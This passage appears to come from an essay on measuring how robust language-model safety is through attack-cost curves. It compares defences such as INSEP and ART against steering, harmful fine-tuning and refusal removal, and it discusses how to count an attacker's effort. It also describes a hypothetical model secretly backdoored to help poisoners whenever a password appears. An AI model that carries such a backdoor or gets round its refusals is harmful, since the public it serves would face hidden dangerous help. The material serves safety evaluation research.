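INSEP performed worst on Mistral-7B, where another defence beat it under the worst attack, though that defence often made the model incoherent or evasive. On Phi-4, INSEP led the model to refuse about 22% of harmless test prompts. An attacker who looks for the direction at other positions in the prompt does better. In one small model, this attacker's worst-case harm was 0.328, and protecting five positions instead of one reduced it to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps. Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP makes such attacks harder but is "not an impossibility result".

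It also does almost nothing against fine-tuning. The table shows harm scores for Llama-3.2-1B, where lower is safer.

| Defence | After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning | After the worst removal of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |

Kuo and colleagues' method, ART, beats INSEP against removal (partly because it makes the model evasive) but does slightly worse than no defence against fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison because it didn't separate the defences. This failure to separate them is the stronger form of the triviality objection, and it took only 100 training steps to produce.

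### Tokens, steps and dollars

One objection to cost curves is that tokens, vector sizes and training steps have no common unit. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic that a computer performs. This count covers training steps, calls to helper models and queries to the target. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects that a single count merges resources with different practical limits, and that outsiders usually can't calculate it for closed models. For example, an attacker with a lot of computing power may still get only fifty queries before the provider closes the account. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records queries, time and operations separately.

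Money is the most general unit, since it can also cover staff and data. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would need to find one universal jailbreak, which works across many requests.

Multiplying a steering vector by a thousand takes no extra effort in any of these units, so a budget in dollars does little to prevent the tie that unlimited steering produces. A separate cap on vector size could prevent it but would need its own justification, as the caps on changes to images do.

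Another drawback of measuring effort in money is that computing gets cheaper. If an attack costs $100 this year and $50 next year, a model that passed at a budget of $75 will fail without having changed. Testers can avoid this by using one year's prices or by counting operations, but attackers' methods also improve. *Fool's Gold* (2026) traces one such improvement, from a handful of training examples to a single prompt. For fixed weights, the minimum number of operations an attack needs never changes, but the best estimate of it falls as methods improve, so any published curve may later turn out to have been too optimistic.

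It also matters whose effort is counted. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak would count as no effort, and argues that such prompts soon stop working because developers patch newer models. That is less reassuring for open-weight models, since the old version stays available and anyone can share an altered copy. A curve that describes the model should include all the effort of finding the attack, while an estimate of the danger to the public should use the effort the next attacker would need.

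The remaining objection is that any cut-off reflects a judgement about acceptable risk. I think this is true but not very damaging, because the limit e on the misbehaviour rate is a judgement of the same kind. Publishing the whole curve lets people with different needs choose their own budgets. If two curves cross, though, somebody has to decide which budgets matter most, and using a summary score only hides that decision. For example, if a score averages the curve from one cent to $26,000, budgets above $1,000 get 96% of the weight on an ordinary scale but 22% on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally.

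### Is the curve still about alignment?

Two models that behave identically can take different amounts of effort to retrain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives the example of a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The output is always zero if a is 0 and b is 1, and also if both are 0. One training step can teach the first version to reproduce its input, but ordinary gradient training never changes the second. No test that only varies the input could tell them apart. If alignment concerns how a model behaves, the two are equally aligned, and the number of training steps measures how robust that behaviour is to retraining.

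For prompts, the distinction is less clear. When model P fails on its 200-token prompt, the unaltered model has misbehaved, and the failure would be just as real if the prompt had cost a million dollars to find. That cost indicates how likely an outsider is to run into the problem, so it is worth measuring, but it doesn't justify ignoring failures that are expensive to find. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model to help poisoners whenever a prompt contains a random 40-character password. No outsider could realistically guess the password, so if the curve covered only prompts and counted the effort of finding them, the model could pass at every realistic budget, even though the developer already knows the password and could get the model's help without searching.
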